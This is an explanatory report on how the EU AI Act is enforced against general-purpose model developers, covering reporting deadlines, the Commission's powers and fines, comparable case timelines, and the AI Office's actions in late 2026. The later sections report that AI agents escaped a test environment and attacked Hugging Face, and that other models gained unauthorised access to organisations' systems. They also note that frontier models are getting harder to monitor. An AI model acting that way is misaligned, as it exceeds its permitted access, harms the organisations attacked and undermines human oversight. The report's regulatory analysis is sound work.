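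Even for signatories, missing a deadline in the voluntary code is not automatically an infringement of the Act. A company that sent its Model Report a month late would lose its easiest way of proving compliance, but the Commission would still have to show a breach of the law before fining it. The Commission would have a simpler case over a late notice, because the Act itself sets the two-week limit.

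### Example: GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the top level for cyber capabilities in its safety policy. On 1 September it placed the model at that level. The release began two days later with customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited it to businesses at first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quoted the company's plan to extend access to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Amazon's cloud customers got general access on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

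A phased release could make it unclear when a model was legally placed on the EU market, but even a limited commercial release counts. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the Act requires the company to publish, gives the date as 3 September. The summary also states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so the extension to August 2027 does not apply.

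Astra is very probably over the computation threshold. The summary puts its training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training operations, a model trained on that much text passes 10^25 once it has about 170 billion parameters:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^11

OpenAI's notice, framework notifications and Model Report are not public, so the dates below are reconstructed from the rules and do not show what OpenAI sent or when.

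| Document | When it would have been due |
|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | Two weeks after OpenAI knew that training would pass the threshold: probably months before release, and 21 August 2026 at the very latest |
| Confirmed framework | Four weeks after the notice, and no later than 20 August 2026 |
| AI Office's access to the framework | Five business days after confirmation, so no later than 27 August 2026 |
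| Model Report | 3 September 2026, or 24 September with an interim report first |
| First six-monthly update | 3 March 2027, if no exception applies and OpenAI sent the report at release |
| Next framework assessment | 3 September 2027 at the latest |

The 21 August date is based on the assumption that OpenAI knew the model's size by 7 August, when it issued its warning. It must have known much earlier if it planned the training run in the usual way. OpenAI may also have met the framework deadline long before, with a version it had confirmed for an earlier model.

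Neither OpenAI's warning nor its designation of the model as Critical had its own reporting deadline. The warning was arguably a reason to reassess the framework, but the Code doesn't say how many days a developer has to do that. The designation belonged in the Model Report. If OpenAI used the full delay, the AI Office could have waited until 24 September for the complete test results, 48 days after the public learned that the model might be dangerous. The Office may well have known more from informal contacts with OpenAI.

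The summary also shows that developers can have little time to assess a finished model. OpenAI gives 6 August as the latest date for its training data, four weeks before release. The Code lets a company reuse earlier assessments that still apply, and OpenAI probably had to do so to meet this schedule.

### Six months of progress between reports

One common measure of progress is the length of task that an AI model can complete, in terms of how long the task would take a skilled person. Suppose this length doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates for the leading models. The growth between two reports is then:

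growth = 2^(months between reports ÷ 4)

If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in the six months between reports. If the best model could handle ten-hour tasks at the time of one report, the best model at the time of the next could handle tasks of about 28 hours. The factor would be 1.8 with a slower doubling time of seven months, and 8 if AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to two months.

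Each new model needs its own report and each upgrade needs an update, so the actual gap between reports is shorter while companies release new models every few months. Reports also cover the six months ahead, so the AI Office should have some idea of what is coming.

The gap grows when a company stops releasing models. Its best public model stays the same, so the six-monthly update lapses, and nothing replaces the last report's description of future plans when it runs out. The next fixed date is the yearly framework assessment, and the company might not send even that. With a four-month doubling time, twelve months allows eightfold growth. The company might send a notice about a new training run in the meantime, but it would give a figure for computation and nothing about the model's abilities. Whether the company's duties extend to the model it is holding back is a separate and harder question.

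The AI Office can narrow the gap without waiting for a new Code. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their model evaluations, including the results, and provide them on request. If the Office requested these from each leading company every two months, the growth between reports would fall from 2.8 times to about 1.4 times for the models they cover.

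## How does the Commission get from a question to a fine, and how long does it take?

Before it can fine a developer of a general-purpose model, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. No deadline applies to the case as a whole. Under other EU digital laws, the Commission has taken between 13 months and more than two years from opening a case to imposing a fine, although several companies changed their conduct much sooner.

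Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act set out the European Commission's powers, and Article 101 covers the fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds the procedure for testing models and for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, 13 days before those powers began.

| Step | What allows it | Time limit | Can the Commission fine a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
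| Dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | The AI Office's own choice | None | No |
| Alert from the scientific panel (90) | A majority of the panel suspects a concrete EU-level risk, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | The AI Office decides what to do within two weeks | Does not apply |
| Request for information (91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Set in each request | Yes |
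| Evaluation of the model (92) | Earlier answers were insufficient, or the Office is investigating systemic risk | Set for giving access; none for the evaluation | Yes |
| Measures (93) | The Commission finds them necessary and appropriate | Normally at least 10 working days for the company to comment first | Yes |
| Fine (101) | An intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days to answer the findings; none for the decision | Does not apply |

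The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can skip the dialogue, and it can fine a company without testing its model.

### Dialogue, complaints and alerts

Articles 91, 92 and 93 each allow the AI Office to start a "structured dialogue" before it uses its powers under that article. A developer that declines to talk risks no fine for that alone, since Article 101 does not list it. False statements are riskier, because Article 101 penalises supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" and does not clearly limit this to answers to formal requests. The Commission could try to apply it to something a company volunteered, though a court might disagree.

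A case can also begin outside the Office. National authorities can ask the Office to request information on their behalf, according to the European Commission. *Article 89*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, gives companies that build products on another company's model the right to complain about that model's developer. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened two days before the enforcement powers began.

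The Office has no deadline for acting on such a complaint. Lawmakers gave it four months to tell a national authority whether it will take up a case about an AI system, but they added no equivalent deadline for models.

The scientific panel can force a quicker decision. *Article 90* of the AI Act (European Commission edition) lets it send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel to support the alert, which means 31 votes if the panel has its maximum of 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

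The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information before it decides, so the deadline is less strict than it seems. It is still one of the few deadlines that bind the Office rather than a company.

A general worry that AI research is speeding up would probably not justify an alert, because the panel has to point to a concrete risk or a particular model. Its members also cannot work for AI developers, so they may lack the evidence. To get it, a member in charge of one of the panel's tasks can, with the support of a third of the panel, ask the AI Office to have the Commission send a request for information. The Office again has two weeks to process the member's request and can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate.

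### Requests for information

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission request the documentation a developer must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, so the power is suitable for routine supervision. It first used the power in August 2026.

The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. The law sets no minimum or maximum time, but the Commission has to consider the company's ability to respond, and it may extend the deadline if the company asks in time and gives good reasons. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission once gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over a risk assessment. A deadline of days could be reasonable for the results of tests that a developer has already run, but not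 for several years of training records.

A developer must answer a request that concerns a general-purpose model and cites Article 91, even if the request is "simple". EU competition law and the Digital Services Act let a company ignore a simple request, but not a request by decision. The European Parliament and Council added this distinction to the AI Act in July 2026 through a new Article 75a, but that article covers AI systems, and they left Article 91 unchanged.

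Article 91 has only one kind of request, and the developer "shall supply the information requested". Mondaq also interprets the two articles this way. OpenAI could therefore lawfully ignore a simple request about ChatGPT, but not an Article 91 request about the model underneath it.

Article 91 requires the Commission to warn a developer, in the request itself, about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not about fines for failing to answer. A company that ignored a request might complain that nobody had warned it. This argument seems weak, because Article 101 expressly lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine.

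Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, both for breaching the underlying duties and for refusing information or access, so a developer can't lower the maximum by hiding a serious breach. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusals, but Article 101 has no such lower tier. Those figures match the ones in Article 99 for misleading information about AI systems.

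The Commission probably cannot force a company to admit to an infringement. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and existing documents but not such an admission. If the same principle applies here, the Commission could ask how much of a company's code its model writes, but could not demand that the company explain how it broke the law.

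### Testing the model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient, but it can investigate systemic risks without sending a request first. Such an investigation typically follows an alert from the panel but does not require one.

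In either case, the Office must first consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board, who cannot veto the evaluation. The Act sets no time limit for the consultation.

The implementing regulation gives the Commission the right to ask for a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it, and its access may include everything that the company's own employees have. It can require the company to switch off logging of its tests, so that the company does not learn what the Commission is looking for.

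An evaluator who can only use the public version of a model may badly underestimate what it can do without its refusals and filters. Employee-level access lets the evaluator remove the filters and test those capabilities.

The Commission may appoint outside experts through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. That is sensible, but many people who know how to test frontier models have recently been paid by the companies that make them. The company can object to an expert, but this does not suspend the evaluation.

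In April 2026 CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called for better rights of defence and more protection for the integrity and security of models in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements*. The security concern is fair, since each additional place that stores a model's weights is another place they could be stolen from. The final rules require the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing the expert, but set no particular standard. Testing on the developer's own premises or servers would avoid most of the risk.

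Each decision requesting access sets a deadline, and the Commission can fine a developer that fails to provide access. The evaluation that follows can last as long as the Office needs. A fixed set of tests might take weeks, but proving that a company's own risk assessment was inadequate would take longer, because the Office would have to show what a competent assessment would have found.

### Orders, commitments and urgent measures

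*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure, but ignoring such a request can lead to a fine.

The Commission can tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the duties for all general-purpose models and the rules on EU representatives. It can require measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

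The Commission's power to order compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. If a developer's security were poor, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but apparently could not order it to improve the security until after an evaluation. It is hard to see why lawmakers would have wanted this. The Commission could sometimes get around this limit by threatening to restrict the model, or by negotiating.

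If, during a structured dialogue, the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks its promise, if the promised measures do not work, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. A large jump in the model's capabilities might well count as such a change.

For AI systems, lawmakers listed breaking a commitment as sufficient grounds for the AI Office to impose a fine. Article 101, which covers fines for models, doesn't list it, so if a model provider broke a commitment, the Commission might have to reopen the case and prove a breach of the Act.

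During this process, Article 94 gives the developer the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products (the text is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*). Article 18 requires an authority to give its reasons, explain how to challenge the decision and normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before it acts. If health, safety or another public interest makes the matter urgent, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

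The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before formal proceedings begin, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can keep a model off the EU market. The Commission might need only days to order them, so this could be the fastest strong power in the regime.

To use this power, the Commission needs evidence that, at first sight, the company has infringed the Act, and a sudden gain in a model's ability is not an infringement. The Commission would therefore struggle to use it to stop a developer that had filed every report and followed its own safety framework, however worrying the model was.

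The legal basis for interim measures is also open to challenge, because the Act's articles on models do not mention them. The Commission introduced them in an implementing act, and the Act authorises such acts to set out arrangements and safeguards, not to create new powers. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the implementing act only describes how to do this urgently. That argument is reasonable, but a company that suddenly lost its European market would test it in court.

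### The fine and the courts

To impose a fine, the Commission first opens formal proceedings. It can use all its other powers before then, so proceedings may open months after its first question. Once they are open, the Commission investigates as far as it needs to and sends the developer its preliminary findings.

The developer has at least 21 days to reply. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft would have allowed as few as 14. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The developer may ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. Its own staff see documents with other parties' secrets removed, while a small number of outside lawyers and experts can normally see everything, on condition that they do not share it with the developer.

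If the Commission still thinks the company intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, it can fine the company. In principle, it could do so about a month after the findings. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision.

Christoph estimates that the 3% ceiling would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Actual fines are usually far below the maximum. In 2025, the Commission fined Apple less than 0.2% of its turnover under the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest digital companies and allows fines of up to 10%.

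The Commission has no clear power to impose daily penalties on a model developer that refuses to cooperate. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, and so does the implementing regulation, but the sentence that grants the power covers only fines. This looks like a drafting mistake. A model developer that keeps refusing therefore faces one large fine, possibly followed by another case, whereas the provider of an AI system would face a penalty that grows every day.

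Time limits will rarely prevent a fine. The Commission has five years to impose one, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, from the day it ends. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

A developer can challenge the decision in the General Court within two months and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Going to court does not automatically suspend the decision, although companies often provide a bank guarantee instead of paying at once. A final judgment can take more than seven years. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice ruled on the final appeal in September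 2024.

### How long have comparable cases taken?

The Commission has not yet completed a case under Article 101. The best guides are its cases under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which follow a similar sequence of findings and reply and involve some of the same companies. Two data-protection cases show what happens when national authorities handle enforcement instead.

| Case | Start | Preliminary findings | Fine | Months from start to fine |
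|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, data protection (France) | 25 May 2018, first complaint | Different procedure | 21 January 2019, €50 million | 8 |
| Apple, Digital Markets Act | 25 March 2024 | 24 June 2024 | 23 April 2025, €500 million | 13 |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act | 25 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 | 23 April 2025, €200 million | 13 |
| OpenAI, data protection (Italy) | 30 March 2023, urgent order | Different procedure | 20 December 2024, €15 million | 21 |
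| X, Digital Services Act | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | 5 December 2025, €120 million | 24 |
| Google, Digital Markets Act | 25 March 2024 | 19 March 2025 | Summer 2026, €890 million | 26 to 29 |

The last row assumes that Google's fine ended the investigations that the Commission opened in March 2024, rather than a later one.

The Apple and Meta cases were the quickest of the Commission's four, probably because the Digital Markets Act sets a 12-month target for decisions. The Commission missed that target by a month for Apple and Meta, and by more than a year for Google. The AI Act, like the Digital Services Act, sets no target, so the 24 months taken in the X case may be the better guide to how long AI Act cases will take.

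Counting from the opening of proceedings also leaves out the time the Commission spent asking questions beforehand. It sent X its first formal request on 12 October 2023, about two months before it opened the case, and fined X nearly 26 months after that request.

Most of the time passed after the preliminary findings. In the Apple case, the Commission took three months to reach them and another ten to impose the fine. In the X case, it took about seven months and then almost 17. The 21-day minimum reply period is therefore a poor guide to how long this stage will last. Companies ask for extensions, argue over access to the file and offer changes, while the Commission's lawyers prepare a decision that has to hold up in court.

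The French case shows how quickly an authority can act when the evidence is easy to get. Campaigners complained about Google in May 2018, as soon as the General Data Protection Regulation began to apply. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, examined what a user had to read and click when setting up an Android phone, so it did not need information from inside Google. It concluded that Google had not explained its use of personal data clearly enough or obtained valid consent.

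All these cases ended in a fine, which makes the process look faster than it is for cases in general. Even X's fine settled only the parts of the proceedings about the misleading "verified" badge, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The harder question of how X dealt with illegal content was still open when the Commission announced the fine.

### Why might AI cases be faster or slower?

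Some breaches of the AI Act would be as easy to prove as Google's in France, such as failing to publish a summary of training content or failing to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission also receives regular documents from the companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, so it would often know more at the start of a case than it did about X. A fine within a year of opening the case seems achievable for breaches this easy to prove.

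The Commission might fine a company even sooner for refusing to answer or for answering falsely, because it would not have to assess the model. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information about the takeover of WhatsApp, five months after formally setting out its objections. But it had received that information in 2014, so detecting a false answer can take much longer than fining the company for it.

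A case about whether a company had properly assessed systemic risk would probably take longer than the case against X, because no court has ruled on what the duty requires. Experts disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities, and a developer with some of the world's best researchers could contest every test the AI Office ran. The AI Office's small team for these models may also have to supervise new releases during the case.

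Politics could slow the process further. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and the US government has repeatedly objected to European fines on American technology companies, sometimes threatening tariffs. The Commission insists that it applies its rules regardless of trade talks. Such threats have probably affected the timing of at least one decision, though outsiders can rarely show this.

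After a serious, visible incident, the Commission would face strong pressure to act faster and could move staff to the case. But this would bring forward an emergency order much more than a fine, because rushing the company's rights of defence would make the Commission more likely to lose in court.

### When does a company change what it is doing?

Companies often change their conduct long before any fine, and sometimes no fine follows. The clearest example is TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok launched it in France and Spain in spring 2024 without first giving the Commission a risk assessment. The Commission demanded the assessment on 17 April, and TikTok missed the 24-hour deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It then promised to withdraw the rewards programme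 from the EU for good, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August, 105 days after the case opened.

The case resembles a plausible one under the AI Act, in which a developer releases a model without a proper risk assessment. The Commission would have similar tools, including requests, interim measures and binding commitments. But the developer would have much more reason to fight. TikTok lost little by giving up one feature of a minor app, whereas a developer asked to withdraw its best model would lose customers to its competitors every day.

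Large companies do change important products during a case, but more slowly. Meta introduced a version of its services with less personalised advertising in November 2024, about eight months after the Commission opened its case and five months before the fine. Apple changed its rules for app developers in June 2025, 15 months after its case opened and at the end of the 60-day deadline in the decision that fined it.

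Italy's ChatGPT case shows how much faster an order can work than a fine. On 30 March 2023, the country's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy the next day and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The fine came almost 20 months after the service returned, and by then OpenAI had replaced the model behind it several times.

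## What has the AI Office done with its powers since August 2026?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent formal questions to dozens of AI companies. It then sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. By 4 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, model evaluations or fines under the rules for general-purpose models. Bloomberg reported that day that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January.

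### The incidents behind the cases

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a multi-step task, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. In mid-July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models left the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack later that month. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), an AFP report published by Boursorama, describes both incidents.

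Both disclosures came before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to demand answers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The complaint was a little unfair, because the AI Office's powers were still days away from taking effect.

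### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, so he has probably seen one of the requests. He says they are titled "Simple request for information", but model developers still have to answer them.

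Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. This is almost certainly wrong, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had already described them in an interview published on 26 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported her saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that she published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

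There were two sets of questions. The first went to developers of the most advanced models and covered three subjects:

- how they protect their models, both physically and against hacking, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

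The second set went to more than 30 companies and covered how they complied with EU copyright rules. Euractiv reported that the Commission chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Many others had published only summaries with little detail.

The copyright questions have little to do with sudden jumps in capability, but they show that the Office asks informally first and uses its formal powers when a company does not reply. The Office also seems willing to give a company another chance. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer a formal request, the Commission can send a second one before it considers a fine, although the Act does not require it to.

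The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September but did not name the companies. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was in "close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It isn't certain that either company received the safety questions in August. Virkkunen had told Euractiv that some developers did not get a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. But in November she said the August requests had gone to all the main AI companies.

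### October: speeches and a disputed date

On 9 October the AI Office's scientific panel held a special meeting about the incidents. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists two other subjects: whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and "recursive self-improvement", or AI systems improving AI systems. The second is the clearest sign that the Commission's advisers are looking at the development that forecasters worry about.

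Virkkunen opened the meeting by saying that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world, and that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not escape. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, quotes these remarks and a speech in Dublin on 14 October, in which Virkkunen said that the Office "has started enforcing these rules" but named no companies.

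Virkkunen also said that AI companies' warnings about their own products could be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports her remarks and names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. Virkkunen saw the risks for now mainly in cybersecurity, with biological weapons a possible danger later.

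On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. At this stage the Commission was asking questions and had not opened proceedings.

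Accounts differ on when the Office first sent formal questions specifically about the incidents. Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission approached both companies in October. But on 9 November, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Office had sent the two companies "specific questions, more questions" on Friday 6 November. The only earlier requests she mentioned were the general ones from August.

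The simplest explanation is that there were incident questions in October and a further round in November. KultureGeek (2026), a French technology site, reports that each company received two requests. That would fit this explanation if neither company got the general request in August. It would also fit one request in August and one in November, with only informal contact in October. The November date is more reliable because it comes from the commissioner in charge.

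### The questions of 6 November and the plan for proceedings

Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* has the fullest account of the Office's questions in November. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had corrected their practices. Virkkunen said that every company had by then answered the August requests and that the Office was analysing the replies.

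The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If developers are losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning, they will also find it harder to notice what the model can do.

KultureGeek, the only source for the date, reports that the replies arrived on 24 November, 18 days after the questions. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that both companies had replied by 4 December, so the Office got its answers within four weeks. The Commission has said only that it is assessing them.

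Bloomberg's report on the planned proceedings relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies will probably argue that the Act exempts research and testing, a dispute that matters beyond these two cases. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the plan, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

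Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. If it opens them in December or January and takes as long as it did with Apple or X, a fine would come between early 2028 and early 2029.

### What did the companies' own reports tell the Commission?

Virkkunen confirmed in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. But she also said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

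Her explanation was that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The summer's events support her. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI says it worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July concerned tests going back to April, so the company may have taken up to three months to discover some of the break-ins.

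The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but this limit does not help with such delays because the five days start only when the company suspects that its model was involved. To hear sooner, the Commission has to make companies watch their models more closely. The August questions about monitoring were therefore well chosen, although they concerned models already on the market, whereas these incidents happened in tests.

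The Commission also has to put together the overall picture itself, because each incident report covers one incident at one company, and no company knows what the others have sent. In November the Office was still asking for a basic fact, the number of incidents so far. Virkkunen said that other companies had also had incidents, so two sets of replies would not give her a complete count.

She did not say which cases the Commission had found in the press, so it is unclear whether any company broke its duty to report. A journalist or a victim may have been quicker than a company that was still checking the facts. It would be more worrying if a company had decided that it did not have to report an incident that happened during testing.

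In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain make the related complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, computation and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter. The summer's incidents are decent evidence for the think tanks' view, though verification would not have helped with break-ins that the companies themselves had missed.

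A jump in a model's ability to do AI research would probably be harder to detect than these incidents were. The victim of a break-in has good reason to speak up, as Hugging Face did. A jump in research ability has no such victim, so the people most likely to alert the Commission are the company's own staff. Mätzler notes that the Office has set up a tool for whistleblowers, which may become one of its more important sources of information if employees trust it.

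The Commission has not publicly described asking any company how much of its research its models now do. The Office does follow the subject, however. According to Uuk, on 16 November it gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, an overview of technical developments that included the automation of AI research. Somebody at the Office now seems to have the job that the Code's drafters had worried nobody was doing, but giving an overview does not replace asking the companies directly.

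### How many people does the Office have?

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. An earlier count in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* was similar.

The two teams have 72 people, about half the Office. Not all of them are available to question developers of frontier models, because the Office has other rules to enforce. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, estimated that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She wanted the Office to concentrate them on the few companies with the most capable models. Pour Demain's target for 2030 is 160 people, more than four times Touzet's estimate.

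This autumn, AI Office staff had to read replies from more than 30 companies about copyright, a second set of replies about safety, and any incident reports and Model Reports that came in. Two sets of formal proceedings would add a good deal of work, because both companies can afford excellent lawyers and the Commission has to be ready to defend every step in court.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, but it is unclear whether the EU's final 2027 budget includes them. The Commission had already estimated that supervising AI systems under the July amendment would take 53 posts, 15 of which it could fill with existing staff. The 38 are probably the remainder. If so, the Office would grow by about a quarter but would not have many more people to notice a jump in a model's abilities.

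The AI Office had already begun recruiting more staff around the start of August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The Office seems least ready to test models. In July, Virkkunen announced a call to strengthen the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity, with the aim of having it operational by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The Commission has been able to demand access to any general-purpose model on the EU market since August, but it may have had good reason to begin with written questions if much of its testing capacity was still months away.

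### Has dialogue or American pressure slowed enforcement?

Before the powers began, a Commission official told Soares that the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Researchers and civil-society groups, including SaferAI, wanted a firmer approach and asked the Commission in an open letter to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet argued that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. Six months from 2 August 2026 is 2 February 2027, so proceedings opened in December or January would fall just within that period.

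The Commission's cases under the Digital Services Act give some idea of a normal pace.

| Case | First formal questions | Proceedings opened | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | 17 April 2024 | 22 April 2024 | 5 |
| X | 12 October 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 67 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, from the November questions | 6 November 2026 | December 2026 or January 2027, as reported | 28 to 86 |
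| OpenAI and Anthropic, from the first general requests | 24 August 2026 | December 2026 or January 2027, as reported | 102 to 160 |

The planned proceedings would come about as quickly as those against X, measured from November. They look slow only when measured from August, so any delay seems to have come before the specific questions.

Dialogue with the companies is a likely cause of that delay. The Commission had known about both companies' incidents since July and gained the power to demand answers on 2 August, but it sent the November questions 96 days later. If Euronews is right, it spent part of that time on documents the companies had supplied voluntarily, which proved insufficient. The Office received answers within four weeks of sending specific questions, so it could have had a first set by early September if it had asked in early August.

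Those answers might have been less detailed, though. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack only in late August, and other incidents came to light after that. The Office may also have learned things informally that helped it ask better questions later. Dialogue probably delayed the Commission by some weeks, but there is no sign so far that it lost a case as a result.

The evidence on American pressure is much weaker. After the Commission fined Google €890 million this summer, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". He has repeatedly said the EU uses its technology laws to target American firms. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to these tensions.

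The Commission nevertheless sent its first requests less than two months after that warning, and the two companies it has pursued furthest are both American, so Trump does not appear to have deterred it. Bloomberg's sources said the decision on proceedings might slip to January. The report gives no reason, but the Commission received the last replies on 24 November and might simply need time to read them.

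The Office sent the November questions three days after the American midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that the EU then renewed its push for a global agreement on AI and hoped that a weakened Trump would make one easier to reach. The Commission might have waited for the elections before pressing two leading American companies, or it might equally have sent the questions that week because they were ready. No official has linked the questions to the elections.

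The hope for a global agreement could still influence what the Commission does next, because a Commission that wants Washington's cooperation has a reason to avoid a quarrel over the best-known American AI companies. But Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states are investigating too, according to ECO. Those investigations make it harder for Washington to present the European cases as an attack on American business.

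## When do forecasters expect the large capability jumps?

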